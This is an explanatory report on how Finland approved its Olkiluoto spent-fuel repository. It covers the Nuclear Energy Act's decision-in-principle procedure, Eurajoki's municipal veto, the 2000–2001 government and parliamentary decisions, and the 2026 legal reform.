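# Finland's decision in principle and Eurajoki's veto over the spent fuel repository

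## What did Finland have to decide about its spent nuclear fuel?

Finland intends to bury the spent fuel from its nuclear power plants in the bedrock of Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki on the west coast. On 22 October 2026 the Finnish government granted the repository an operating licence, the first in the world for the disposal of spent fuel according to *Historiallinen päätös* (2026), an announcement by Posiva, the company in charge. The approvals behind the licence go back more than forty years. Eurajoki's municipal council could have stopped the project but voted for it in January 2000. The government approved the project in principle that December, and Parliament ratified the decision in May 2001. By then Posiva had studied the deep rock at the site only from the surface and through boreholes, and its evidence of long-term safety was still incomplete.

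### Spent fuel and how the repository would contain it

Reactor fuel consists of small ceramic pellets of uranium oxide inside long metal rods. After some years in the core, the rods no longer sustain the chain reaction well, and the operator replaces them. The spent fuel is still mostly uranium, but it also contains fragments of split atoms and a small share of plutonium and other heavy elements that formed when uranium absorbed neutrons.

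These substances decay at very different speeds. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which account for much of the early heat and radiation, halve about every 30 years and are almost gone after a few centuries. Plutonium-239 halves about every 24,000 years, so around 6% of it remains after 100,000 years. For now, the Finnish plants keep their spent fuel in pools of water, which cool it and block its radiation. Pools work well for decades, but they need staff, electricity and a functioning state, and nobody can guarantee those for as long as the plutonium lasts.

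Geological disposal is intended to work without caretakers. At Olkiluoto, an above-ground encapsulation plant will seal the fuel into copper and cast-iron canisters, which will then go into bentonite-lined holes in tunnels 400 to 450 metres deep (World Nuclear News, *Posiva completes test transport at encapsulation plant*, 2026). The iron gives the canister its strength and the copper resists corrosion. Bentonite is a clay that swells when wet, so it closes the gap around the canister and slows groundwater, the most likely carrier of anything that leaks. The surrounding rock is 1.9 billion years old, according to World Nuclear News' *Drilling of deposition holes starts at Onkalo* (2026).

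Posiva adapted this design from a Swedish concept, KBS-3. It is meant to isolate the waste for at least 100,000 years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review*. Finnish rules, set out in the Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001), also require the barriers to back each other up, so that neither a fault in one of them nor a foreseeable change in the geology endangers long-term safety.

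The licence allows Posiva to dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium (tU, the authorities' unit for spent fuel), or about 3,300 canisters. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that Posiva plans to bury no more than 60 canisters a year and to continue into the 2120s. It will then fill and close the tunnels, and responsibility for the fuel will pass to the state. The licence expires at the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026), so a later government will have to rule on the project again while disposal is still under way.

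A regulator can't run a 100,000-year trial before deciding, but it can judge a safety case, which is the structured argument and evidence that a facility will meet its safety requirements. For a repository, this includes measurements of the rock, experiments on copper and clay, models of groundwater, calculations of the radiation dose that people might receive if barriers fail, and a list of assumptions. *Spent Nuclear Fuel Management and Disposal in Finland* (Palonen, 2016), by Erkki Palonen of Posiva, quotes the conclusion of the company's 2012 safety case that disposal can be safe provided that Posiva carries it out in line with the assumptions in the safety case. Much of a regulator's work is checking whether those conditions hold.

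### The companies and the public bodies

Two companies generate nuclear power in Finland. Teollisuuden Voima (TVO) now runs three reactors at Olkiluoto, and Fortum runs two at Loviisa on the south coast. TVO's owners include large industrial companies and more than a hundred municipal electricity companies, while the Finnish state owns 51% of Fortum, according to Finnish Energy's *Safely in the ancient bedrock* (2023). TVO and Fortum jointly own Posiva, which they set up in 1995 to build and run the repository. The licence applicant therefore belongs to the companies that produce the waste, and the state, which grants the licence, is also an indirect owner of the applicant through Fortum.

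Finnish law makes the producers of nuclear waste responsible for managing it and paying for it, and they save towards the cost in advance through the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund. According to Demokraatti, the 2026 licence makes Posiva responsible for carrying out the project safely, and TVO and Fortum responsible for its finances.

A ministry receives the applications, collects statements and prepares the government's decisions. This was the Ministry of Trade and Industry in 2000 and is now the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment. The regulator, the Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK), reviews the safety evidence at every stage. Eurajoki, a municipality of about 6,000 people, acts through its elected council. The government decides on each application. Its first decision, the decision in principle, is a ruling that a nuclear facility is in the overall interest of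 society, and Parliament has to ratify it.

### From disposal abroad to disposal at home

Planning for the waste began in the 1970s, during construction of the first nuclear plants. Early studies covered extra storage and reprocessing, the chemical separation of uranium and plutonium from the rest of the spent fuel. In 1983 the government set a schedule. By the end of 2000, a site was to be ready and studied well enough "so that the repository can be built if required", as quoted by Palonen. Disposal would follow from about 2020. The 1983 ruling set out a national programme and did not approve any particular facility, although English translations also call it a decision in principle.

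"If required" was a real condition, because the original intention was to dispose of the fuel "abroad", according to Posiva's *Selecting the Site*. Research on Finnish rock was a precaution in case that failed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's summary of a 2001 workshop, *Stakeholder Involvement and Confidence in the Process of Decision-making* (2002), reports Jussi Manninen of the Ministry of Trade and Industry as saying that the government ruled out storage as a long-term method in 1983.

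Imatran Voima, the predecessor of Fortum, kept the spent fuel from Loviisa for about five years and then returned it to its supplier in the Soviet Union, later Russia. The other company, TVO, had no such arrangement, so it began the search for a Finnish site alone.

The Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, in force from 1988, set out who is responsible for nuclear waste and how a nuclear facility gets permission. It also gave the host municipality a veto over the decision in principle. In September 1993, after nine months of debate, Parliament refused a proposal by TVO and Imatran Voima for a new reactor, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. The vote was 107 to 90, according to Down To Earth's *Row n-gulfs Finland* (2002). The repository would also need a majority in Parliament, and the refusal showed the two companies that they could not take one for granted.

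The 1994 amendment to the Nuclear Energy Act had the most direct effect because it prohibited the export and import of nuclear waste. Shipments from Loviisa to Russia ended in 1996. Imatran Voima, like TVO, now had to dispose of its spent fuel in Finland, so the two companies formed Posiva. A Finnish repository had become a necessity rather than a fallback, but its site, method and timing were still undecided.

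Posiva's 1999 application, as the Finnish Government summarises it, dealt briefly with the alternatives to a repository. Posiva argued that water pools could not count as permanent disposal under Finnish law, that reprocessing would leave high-level waste that also needed burial, and that research into making the waste less hazardous would not remove the need for a repository within the next few decades. These are an applicant's arguments, though Posiva's reading of the law is hard to dispute. Some opponents rejected the law's premise. A representative of the Lovisa movement, a local protest group in Loviisa, told the 2001 workshop that the group preferred long-term surface storage to any underground repository.

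### From 327 blocks of rock to four sites

TVO began its search for a repository site in 1983 by considering the whole country. According to *Summary report of the experiences from TVO's site investigations* (Öhberg, Saksa and colleagues, 1994), geologists used satellite images and maps to divide the bedrock into 327 blocks of 100 to 200 square kilometres each, with major fracture zones as their boundaries. They assumed that any future movement would happen mainly along these zones, so a repository inside a block, away from its edges, should stay undisturbed.

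Screening for population density, transport links, nature reserves, groundwater basins and land-use plans reduced the 327 blocks to 162, and closer geological study reduced those to 61. The geologists marked out 134 smaller areas of 5 to 10 square kilometres inside these blocks and kept 101 after further checks. They preferred gentle terrain, which has little slope to drive groundwater, and ordinary rock that nobody is likely to mine. The authorities reviewed the list in 1986, and 16 areas dropped out, some because of plans to protect them, which left 85.

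Olkiluoto had what Öhberg and colleagues call a "special position" in all this. Geologists studied it separately, partly because it lay so close to the power plant that the fuel would hardly have to travel. In 1987 TVO chose five areas for fieldwork, Olkiluoto among them, and drilled boreholes as deep as 1,000 metres. At the end of 1992 it kept three:

- Olkiluoto in Eurajoki
- Romuvaara in Kuhmo
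- Kivetty in Äänekoski

In 1997, after the export ban, Posiva added a fourth candidate site, Hästholmen, the island in Loviisa where Fortum's reactors stand. Two of the four candidates were next to a nuclear plant, and neither seems to have become a candidate mainly because of the national screening.

Posiva concluded that all four sites were suitable. The law did not require the best location in Finland, as Palonen points out, and the safety assessment did not produce an objective ranking of the four. The choice depended on other differences, above all how willing people were to accept the facility. According to Posiva, local consent was highest in Eurajoki and Loviisa, and Olkiluoto, in Eurajoki, had more room for a repository than Loviisa and already held more of the fuel. On 26 May 1999 Posiva applied for a decision in principle and named Olkiluoto as the only site.

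### The decision steps, 1983 to 2026

In 2004 Posiva began excavating ONKALO, an underground research facility at Olkiluoto that later became part of the repository. Construction of the repository itself started in December 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator in final stages of Finnish repository licence review*. Drilling of the first deposition hole for actual use began in August 2026.

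The government granted the operating licence in October 2026, but STUK must inspect the facility and confirm that it is ready before disposal can begin. In the summer Posiva had hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Onkalo SNF repository passes safety assessment* (2026), but after the licence it gave no date. In November it moved a transport cask to the encapsulation plant for the first time, without fuel in it. Disposal had still not begun as of 24 November 2026, when World Nuclear News reported that the facilities had yet to enter service and that another cask test would follow, with no date set.

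The table lists the points at which a body could approve, delay or stop the project, and the laws and applications that created those points.

| Date | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Government | Sets the schedule: a site by the end of 2000, disposal from about 2020 |
| 1986 | Authorities | Review TVO's screening; 85 of 101 areas remain |
| 1987 | TVO | Chooses five areas for fieldwork |
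| December 1987 | Parliament | Nuclear Energy Act, in force from 1988 |
| End of 1992 | TVO | Narrows the search to three sites |
| September 1993 | Parliament | Refuses a new reactor, 107 to 90 |
| 1994 | Parliament | Bans the export and import of nuclear waste |
| 1997 | Posiva | Adds Loviisa as the fourth site |
| 26 May 1999 | Posiva | Applies for a decision in principle for Olkiluoto |
| January 2000 | STUK | Finds no safety reason against a favourable decision in principle |
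| January 2000 | Eurajoki's council | Votes in favour, 20 to 7; opponents appeal |
| 17 November 2000 | Eurajoki's council | Its favourable statement becomes legally valid |
| 21 December 2000 | Government | Makes the decision in principle, for about 4,000 tU |
| 18 May 2001 | Parliament | Ratifies it, 159 to 3 |
| January and May 2002 | Government, then Parliament | Approve room for 2,500 tU more, from a third Olkiluoto reactor |
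| May and July 2010 | Government, then Parliament | Approve room for fuel from a fourth Olkiluoto reactor, which TVO never built; the government refuses the same for a third Loviisa reactor |
| 28 December 2012 | Posiva | Applies for the construction licence |
| 2015 | STUK | Gives a favourable statement on construction |
| November 2015 | Government | Grants the construction licence |
| 30 December 2021 | Posiva | Applies for the operating licence |
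| 4 August 2026 | STUK | Finds that the facility meets the safety requirements for operation |
| 22 October 2026 | Government | Grants the operating licence; disposal has not begun |

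## How do the decision in principle and the municipal veto work in law?

Sections 11 to 15 of Finland's Nuclear Energy Act set out the procedure that Posiva entered in May 1999. The official English translation, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987), includes amendments up to 2020, so some provisions are newer than the Eurajoki decision. But the main tests already applied in December 2000, when the Finnish Government set them out in nearly the same words. The translation now uses "overall good of society" instead of the overall interest of society.

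Under section 11, a company that wants to build a nuclear facility "of considerable general significance" needs a decision in principle before it can get a construction licence. This covers reactors with a thermal power above 50 megawatts, repositories for nuclear waste, and other facilities that hold comparable amounts of nuclear material. According to Penttinen's *Nuclear Energy in Finland* (2025), a legal overview, the decision lets the company continue preparing and fulfils one of the conditions for a construction licence. It doesn't permit construction.

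### The application, the statements and the hearing

The company applies to the government, and the ministry responsible for energy handles the application. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *Nuclear Energy Decree* (1988), which fills in the details of the Act, requires the company to name the site, purpose and scale of the facility. The company must also describe its finances and expertise, the need for the project, the suitability of the site and its plans for waste, and attach an environmental impact assessment. On technology, it has to provide only an outline of the technical principles and a description of the safety principles.

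An application may cover several alternatives. If the government and Parliament accept more than one, the company chooses between them, Penttinen explains. Fennovoima, a company that planned a new reactor in the 2000s, assessed three possible sites before it applied. The council of Pyhäjoki, a candidate host, voted 16 to 5 in favour of the plant while two other locations were still under consideration, World Nuclear News reported in *Finnish municipality favours Fennovoima plant*.

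Section 12 obliges the ministry to obtain four kinds of response:

- a preliminary safety appraisal from STUK
- a statement from the Ministry of the Environment
- a statement from the council of the host municipality
- statements from the neighbouring municipalities

The Decree adds the interior and defence ministries and several regional authorities. STUK must also attach the view of an outside advisory committee on nuclear safety. The ministry must give the government a review of the nuclear waste management methods in use or under development, including their safety, cost and suitability for Finland. The government should therefore have some account of the alternatives besides the applicant's when it rules on a repository.

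In its guidance, *Before construction of nuclear facility*, the regulator STUK says that its appraisal at this point does not yet examine the facility's technology and safety in detail, and it calls the decision "partly political in nature". When the application concerns a reactor, there may be no particular design to appraise, because the company doesn't need to have invited bids.

Section 13 governs the public hearing. The company writes a general report on the project, its environmental effects and its safety, and the ministry checks it. The company then delivers the report to every household in the host municipality and to other homes close by. It must also put copies in the municipal offices at least a month before a public meeting, which the ministry holds in the host municipality. People can give their opinions there or send them in writing, and the ministry passes them to the government,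 which must receive them before it decides but has no duty to follow them. The Act doesn't require a referendum.

### Three tests with different burdens of proof

Section 14 requires the government to check two conditions before it makes a judgement on the project. If either condition fails, the government can't reach that judgement, so even a project with enormous national benefits can't proceed if the host municipality refuses it.

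The government has to confirm that the municipality's statement expresses support for the facility, which is mostly a matter of reading it. The government may not weigh a refusal against the needs of the electricity system or the preferences of other regions. Penttinen calls the favourable opinion an "absolute prerequisite". A council that sends no statement, or sends one that takes no position, has not expressed support.

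The safety condition works the opposite way. The government must establish that there are "no facts indicating a lack of sufficient prerequisites" for a facility that meets section 6, which requires nuclear energy to be safe and to cause no harm to people, the environment or property. The application fails on this ground only if somebody has found a reason to think that a safe facility is not possible, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that the facility will be safe.

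Missing evidence matters less for a decision in principle than for an operating licence. For example, the evidence on how fast copper corrodes in a site's groundwater may be favourable, unfavourable or too thin to tell. Seriously unfavourable evidence should block a decision in principle. Thin evidence need not block one, but it should block an operating licence if the safety of the canisters depends on the corrosion rate.

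For the later licences, the burden of proof shifts to the company. Section 19 allows a construction licence only if the plans for the facility meet the safety requirements. Section 20 allows an operating licence only if the facility itself and the way the company will run it meet the same standard. STUK must also confirm that the facility complies before operation starts. Section 7e, which Parliament added after the Eurajoki decision, sets the general rule that a company must have "reliably proven" its compliance.

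The early condition is probably a little stronger than the wording of section 14 suggests. STUK actively looks for problems, and the company must give it whatever information it needs for its appraisal. Since 2015 the government has also had to attach the conditions needed to implement the Act's safety requirements, and to consider STUK's proposals when doing so. But finding no obstacle is still much less than demonstrating safety, and STUK can honestly give a favourable opinion while many questions remain open.

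It is sensible to start with a weak test because the company has only an outline of a facility at this stage, and detailed proof would take many years and a great deal of money. If the law required that proof first, the company would have to spend most of the money before anyone had decided whether the country wanted the facility. The drawback is that the public may take "the authorities have approved it" to mean that the facility has been found safe, when the authorities have only found no reason to stop.

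The government considers the overall interest of society only when both conditions hold. It weighs benefits against drawbacks and pays particular attention to three matters: the country's need for the project in its energy supply, the suitability of the site and the environmental effects, and the arrangements for nuclear fuel and waste. The list was plainly written with power plants in mind. A repository produces no electricity and contributes to energy supply by taking care of the waste from plants that do. The Decree allows for this by calling for applicants to explain how their project affects waste management at Finland's other nuclear facilities.

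The Act sets no threshold or method for the weighing. Penttinen describes it as a matter of policy discretion, which is also why nobody can appeal against the decision in principle or Parliament's vote on it. An opponent who thinks the government has misjudged the national interest has to contest the decision politically. The applicant also depends on politics, because meeting both conditions gives it no right to a favourable decision.

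### What the veto covers and where it ends

The council of the municipality where the facility would stand holds the veto. The Act sets no special majority for it, so the council decides by a simple majority of the votes, as it does on other business. Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7, but a vote of 14 to 13 would have had the same legal effect.

Sections 11 to 15 also don't require the council to give reasons. It may refuse because it doubts the geology, fears for the price of farmland or dislikes the company, and it may agree mainly for the tax revenue. The government checks whether the council supports the project, but neither the government nor STUK is responsible for judging the council's reasons. Residents can challenge the council's decision in court, as opponents did in Eurajoki, but the court considers only whether the council acted lawfully.

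The Act has no rule on what happens if the host municipality's council withdraws its support. The government must confirm that support before making the decision in principle, so a withdrawal before then would presumably stop the project. A later withdrawal has no effect under the Act. Section 18 makes a construction licence depend on a decision in principle that Parliament has left in force and on the requirements of section 19. Neither section requires the host's continuing support, and section 20 doesn't mention it for the operating licence.

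This is unlikely to be an oversight. In 2011 Parliament added a municipal veto over uranium and thorium mining to section 21, under which the municipality must support the granting of the licence itself. Legislators could have done the same for repositories and reactors, but they left the host municipality's veto at the decision in principle.

A municipality keeps some indirect control over construction. Section 19 requires a local detailed plan, the binding map of permitted land uses, to reserve the site for a nuclear facility. The municipal council approves such plans or delegates that power to its executive or a committee, according to the City of Kuopio's *Land use planning system in Finland* (2026). A council that hasn't yet approved a plan can therefore hold up a construction licence. This power is harder to use than the veto, because the municipality has to prepare a draft, consult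 the public and follow planning law, whereas section 14 lets it refuse without giving reasons. The council also loses most of this leverage once the plan is in force.

The municipality regains its full veto whenever a company needs a new decision in principle. Posiva needed one each time it wanted room for fuel from another reactor, and each time the government had to check again that Eurajoki was in favour. It is less clear how much a company may change its project before it needs a new decision. Penttinen notes that the Act has no procedure for altering a decision in principle, so the authorities have had to judge proposed changes case by case.

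Neighbouring municipalities have a much smaller role. The ministry must ask them for statements under section 12, but only the host's statement counts under section 14. Penttinen connects the veto with municipal self-determination, which partly explains the distinction, because the facility takes up the host's land and depends on the host's planning decisions, while a neighbour keeps control of its own territory. But transport routes and groundwater cross municipal borders, while only the host collects the property tax. In *Loviisan kaupungin asiantuntijalausunto* (2026), a statement to Parliament, the city of Loviisa says that property tax from its nuclear plant helps support its investments and public services. The municipality that can stop a project is thus the one with the most to gain from accepting it, while a neighbour may share some of the risk and can only comment. Giving the neighbours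 a veto as well would correct that imbalance, but it would let any one of several small councils block a national project.

### Parliament's vote and the limit on early spending

The government sends a favourable decision in principle to Parliament without delay, but it doesn't send a refusal, so Parliament can't use this procedure to revive a project the government has turned down. Under section 15, Parliament may overturn the decision "as such" or leave it in force "as such". It can't reduce the size of the repository, move it, or add a condition about compensation or further research. Section 18 requires Parliament to have decided that the decision remains in force, so Parliament can't ratify it through inaction.

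Parliament can't amend a decision in principle, so members who like the project but dislike its terms must accept or reject it whole. They can put their wishes on record separately. In 2014 Parliament approved a supplementary decision for Fennovoima's reactor by 115 votes to 74 and also called on the government to assess whether the Nuclear Energy Act needed a general revision, according to Industrial Info's *Finland Green Lights Hanhikivi Nuclear Project*. The ban on amendments clearly benefits the host municipality, because Parliament can't change the project after the municipal council has voted to support it.

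A vote between yes and no is worth little if "no" has already become too expensive. Section 15 therefore forbids the applicant to take steps whose economic weight might restrict the freedom of Parliament and the government to decide. Section 30 of the Nuclear Energy Decree lists them:

- a financially binding contract for the delivery or manufacture of the facility or an essential part of it
- manufacture of such parts by the applicant itself
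- excavation of considerable underground facilities for the project

The Decree makes an exception for steps that would together cause only minor losses if the project did not go ahead.

In a large construction project, a company can order the main components, hire people and start digging before the politicians vote, so that a refusal would mean writing off the money and dismissing the workers. The limit keeps those losses low until the vote, but it covers only the steps on the list. Decades of site research can build up commitment too, and the list doesn't mention payments or loans to the host municipality, such as those in the contract that Posiva and Eurajoki signed in 1999.

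For a repository, the ban on excavation also limits what anyone can know about safety. The best evidence about rock at a depth of 400 metres comes from tunnels at that depth, and a research facility on the scale of ONKALO would be difficult to justify as a minor expense. One effect of the Finnish Government's decision in December 2000 was permission to proceed to underground research. The law therefore requires little proof of safety at a stage when its spending limit keeps the applicant from gathering the strongest evidence, and the safety case for a deep repository is almost inevitably incomplete at the decision in principle.

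Ratification ends the spending limit, so the company can then spend large sums on the project before it has a construction licence. Posiva bore the risk of losing this money, because the 2000 decision gave it no right to compensation if the government later refused the licence. The decision would also lapse if Posiva did not apply for the licence within 15 years of Parliament's vote. Penttinen recounts that TVO gave up its fourth Olkiluoto reactor after the government refused to extend a similar five-year deadline.

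### The new Nuclear Energy Act

Much of this procedure is about to change. The government sent Parliament (the Eduskunta) a bill for a completely new Nuclear Energy Act on 12 March 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*). Parliament held the first reading on 12 June (Eduskunta minutes, *Punkt i protokollet PR 65/2026 rd*, 2026) and has since passed the Act (Eduskunta's notice to the government, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026). The new Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The 1987 Act applies until then and was in force when Posiva received its operating licence in October.

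The reform is meant to make nuclear projects quicker and more predictable, above all for small modular reactors, which developers hope to build in series and place near the towns they would heat. Talousvaliokunta's *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), a report by Parliament's economic affairs committee, describes how the bill rearranges the steps.

| | 1987 Act | New Act, as the committee describes it |
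|---|---|---|
| Who makes the decision in principle | The government | The government; the ministry for power plants of up to 50 megawatts thermal |
| Parliament's part | Upholds or overturns the decision | Receives the government's decision as a report |
| Site and technology | Part of the decision in principle, in outline | Separate assessments by STUK; land-use planning settles the site |
| Environmental impact assessment of the project | Before the decision in principle | At the construction licence stage |
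| Host municipality's support | Before the decision in principle | Before the authorities can take up an application for a construction licence |

The plainest change is that Parliament loses its vote on individual plants. Under the consultation draft, it would only be informed of them, as Helsinki Times reported in *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law*. The Commerce Committee (Talousvaliokunta) defended the change by arguing that Parliament decides through the Act itself what makes a nuclear project acceptable. The Constitutional Law Committee found the change compatible with the constitution's division of powers. During the plenary debate, recorded in Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd* (2026), an opposition speaker argued that the government could decide on small reactors but Parliament should keep the decision on large ones, because projects with such lasting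 effects need democratic backing. The opposition also wanted the decision in principle to keep STUK's preliminary appraisal, the host municipality's support and the environmental assessment. In the second reading, the Social Democrat Juha Viitala objected instead to letting nuclear weapons into Finland and called the bill otherwise acceptable (Eduskunta, 2026).

The bill keeps the municipal veto but moves it from the decision in principle to the construction licence stage. The new decision in principle takes no position on the site, so there may not yet be a host municipality to ask. Under section 305, the construction licence procedure can start only with the host's support, whatever the type of facility. The host also gains a right to appeal against the construction licence. For the operating and decommissioning licences, the authorities will ask the host and nearby municipalities for statements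 but will not need their support.

The new rules extend local power over the smallest reactors. The 1987 Act requires a decision in principle only above 50 megawatts, so the host municipality of a smaller plant has no veto under section 14 and has to rely on its planning powers. Under the new rules it can refuse such a plant outright. Talousvaliokunta stressed that local influence would become more important as plants move closer to where people live.

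For a repository, voting later makes the veto better informed but harder to use. Posiva applied for its construction licence in December 2012, eight years after it began to excavate ONKALO. If its project had otherwise run the same way under the new rules, Eurajoki's council could have waited until about then to vote, and would have known far more about the rock than it did in January 2000. But the government would already have declared the project to be in the overall interest of society, and there would have been long tunnels under the island.

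The city of Loviisa, the other existing nuclear municipality, backed Eurajoki's demand that the host municipality's support be required for the decision in principle whenever the site is known, and again for every later licence, including those that STUK grants. Both municipalities also asked that no foreign waste end up in their area without their express consent. The bill keeps the ban on disposing of foreign waste in Finland but lets the government license its treatment and temporary storage. The committee gives Posiva's encapsulation plant as an example. A licence to treat or store nuclear waste will also need the host municipality's support.

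## What did the government and Parliament decide in 2000 and 2001?

On 21 December 2000 the government ruled that a repository at Olkiluoto for the spent fuel of Finland's four existing reactors was in the overall interest of society. It had found that both legal conditions were met, because Eurajoki's council was in favour and STUK knew of nothing that would prevent a safe facility. The government also had to decide how large the repository could be and on what terms Posiva could continue.

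### From 9,000 tonnes to 4,000

Posiva's application of May 1999 covered between 2,600 and 9,000 tonnes of uranium (tU). The upper figure assumed that the existing reactors would run for up to 60 years and that Finland would build two more. On 23 November 2000, four weeks before the decision, Posiva wrote to the government and cut the total to 6,500 tU. The reduction was about the amount a second new reactor would have produced. Posiva asked the government to rule immediately on about 4,000 tU from the existing reactors and to leave the remaining 2,500 tU until later. That remainder would come from a new reactor for which TVO had applied only eight days before the letter, according to the chronology in *Ydinjäteihme suomalaisittain*, a book of social science studies by Raittila, Hokkanen and colleagues (2002).

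The government agreed to split the application, as Posiva had asked in November. It also gave its own reasons for not approving extra capacity in advance. Nobody had yet decided to run the existing reactors beyond their current licences or to build new ones, and the law banned the disposal of foreign waste. The government wrote that, in these circumstances, a repository larger than the existing plants required would not support the purpose of national legislation.

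It didn't explain how the ban on foreign waste affected the size of the repository. The most likely explanation is that spare room would have had no lawful use yet and might have made people suspect that Finland meant to import waste. Members of Parliament certainly had that worry in mind. In its report on the decision, Finnish Parliament's *Talousvaliokunnan mietintö 6/2001 vp* (2001), the Economic Affairs Committee cited studies concluding that the European Union could not force a member state to accept other members' waste, and pointed out that the decision allowed room only for waste from Finland's existing plants.

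The government also reasoned that if the reactors ran for longer, their extra fuel would first have to cool in interim storage, which would leave enough time to extend the repository.

The Finnish Government's *Valtioneuvoston periaatepäätös 21 päivänä joulukuuta 2000* (2000) bases the permitted volume on the existing plants' operating licences in force at any given time (*kulloinkin voimassa olevien*). A reactor with a renewed licence could therefore add to the permitted volume without a new decision in principle, as long as the total stayed at or below about 4,000 tU. The English translation obscures this by referring to "valid operating licences", which sounds like the licences of December 2000.

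### The government's reasons

The government closed with a list of twelve considerations. Many of them also appear in Posiva's application, and Raittila and Petteri Suominen write in their chapter of the book that the government's decision largely followed Posiva's arguments. Four of the considerations matter most: national responsibility for the waste, fairness to later generations, the need to keep Finnish expertise, and the lack of another workable method.

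National responsibility was a matter of law, and the government described the law correctly. The export ban was a political choice that Parliament had made in 1994 and could have reversed, but the government treated it as settled. It wrote that nothing had changed in energy policy, the economy or international conditions that would justify altering the principles or the timetable, so anyone who wanted a different course had to show what had changed. It even counted the responsibility to keep to earlier schedules, the oldest of them from 1983, as a reason in its own right. Keeping to these schedules had advantages, but their age was not evidence that the plan was good.

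The government's argument about later generations rests on a value judgement that people who use nuclear electricity should not leave the waste, or the duty to look after it, to their descendants. Few people would object to that principle, but it doesn't settle the choice between burial and storage. Storage leaves later generations with work and costs, while burial leaves them with a risk that is probably small but would be hard to correct. Which burden is heavier depends on the chance of a leak and on how much one values their freedom to choose another method.

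The government considered it "highly probable" that Finnish expertise would stay at its current level if the work continued without interruption. This is plausible, since specialists tend to leave a stalled programme, but the government gave no evidence for it. It also supports continued research more than it supports a decision in principle. Greenpeace argued that the state should have obliged Posiva to continue its research without such a decision.

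The government's claim about alternatives comes closest to a finding. It said that no other technically feasible methods "that would comply with the Nuclear Energy Act" were in view. STUK agreed with Posiva that neither reprocessing nor transmutation (the conversion of long-lived substances into less hazardous ones) would remove the need for a repository, and it considered disposal in bedrock the option with the fewest safety uncertainties in Finland. But continued storage was also feasible, and both power companies were already doing it. It was excluded only because the Act calls for permanent disposal, which is a legal reason rather than a technical one.

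Pekka Hokkanen, in the same book as Raittila and Suominen, argues that the environmental impact assessment had already narrowed the choice. The early stage of the assessment prompted some discussion of alternatives, but this faded, and politicians received geological disposal as a "finished package" to accept or reject. The Green environment minister, Hassi, made a similar complaint in Parliament in February 2001, saying that Finland had not seriously studied the other options.

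The government also went further on safety than the law required. It wrote that the proposed method was safe "according to the current knowledge", and that studies showed a repository at Olkiluoto would meet the safety requirements in the short and long term. STUK had supported only the weaker statement that nothing known ruled out a safe repository. In May 2001, Parliament's Economic Affairs Committee recorded STUK's view that nobody had yet demonstrated safety with the certainty required for a construction licence.

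### What Posiva could do next

The decision allowed Posiva to build underground research facilities and study the site in detail. Lehto and Vuorio (2013), both of Posiva, write in *Current Status of the Nuclear Waste Management Programme in Finland* that this phase aimed to "confirm – or refute" that Olkiluoto was suitable. Posiva could also plan to bury small amounts of other nuclear waste from the existing plants, if STUK agreed.

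The government stated that it would reconsider the overall interest of society when it decided on each of the two later licences. Posiva would have no right to compensation if the government refused the construction licence. The decision would lapse unless the company applied for that licence within 15 years of Parliament's vote, that is, by May 2016.

The government also set out what Posiva had to supply before it could get a construction licence:

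- evidence that the canisters and the tunnel filling would work in salty groundwater and in the heat from the fuel
- a report showing that radioactive substances would not move through the bedrock in a way that harmed people, property or the environment, including the sea
- studies of how safely the fuel could travel to Olkiluoto by each possible method
- plans for reopening the repository, with the technology, the safety of the work and an up-to-date estimate of the cost

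The last item goes back to March 1999, when the government was adopting general safety rules for disposal. The environment minister, Haavisto of the Greens, proposed that it must be possible to reopen a repository, and the government accepted this unanimously, Raittila and colleagues report. The decision of 2000 made the general rule more specific by requiring plans and a cost estimate for reopening. It also required that the ability to reopen the repository must not weaken its long-term safety, so Posiva couldn't simply leave the tunnels accessible for as long as anybody might want the fuel back.

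Retrieving the spent fuel would be slow. The Economic Affairs Committee said a crew would have to remove the tunnel seal, dig out the filling and treat the bentonite until the canister came loose. After final closure, the crew would first have to clear the shafts and the central tunnel. The committee accepted that this was possible with 2001 technology. It thought that if reprocessing ever became profitable, whoever wanted the fuel should pay to recover it.

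The ministry also kept the power to change the plan. It could order the nuclear companies to follow the development of other methods and report whether these affected the case for the repository.

### Two committees

Parliament first debated the decision on 7 February 2001 and sent it to the Economic Affairs Committee, which had to obtain the Environment Committee's opinion. The Environment Committee did more to examine the critics' case, hearing Greenpeace and the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation as well as Posiva, STUK and the ministries. Its opinion of 16 March, Finnish Parliament's *Ympäristövaliokunnan lausunto 2/2001 vp* (2001), narrows the realistic options to two: continue towards disposal in bedrock, or keep the fuel in supervised storage indefinitely and wait for better technology.

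Some of the experts it heard thought underground research was premature and feared that the excavation would damage the site. They doubted that Olkiluoto was the best location available and said that Posiva had paid too little attention to the next ice age. They based part of their case on Britain, where the authorities refused the waste company Nirex permission for underground research at Sellafield in 1997 because the rock was complex, the science had gaps, and digging might do harm.

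The committee replied that Finland had chosen its site through a long screening process, unlike Britain, and that building the repository would disturb the rock in much the same way as a research tunnel. It asked for a thorough and public review of the undisturbed state of the bedrock before any digging started. On the general case for waiting, it made three points:

- Storage above ground is exposed to sabotage, social instability and natural disasters, which made it the greater risk in the committee's view.
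- The power companies should dispose of the fuel while they still exist. The reactors had 20 to 40 years left, and nobody could be sure that Finland would have any nuclear plants after that.
- Decision-makers seldom, if ever, have complete information.

The point about the companies is the strongest because it gives a reason to act before the science is complete. But it is a reason to have the money and the plan ready in time, and Finland already had a fund for the money. The remark about incomplete information applies to nearly every decision and would support waiting just as well.

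The committee accepted the gaps because it saw the decision in principle as only an "interim decision" (*välipäätös*) that moved the project to its next stage of research. It wrote that many open questions about disposal in bedrock had to be resolved before the final decision. It therefore asked that Parliament receive a report on the new studies before the government granted a construction licence.

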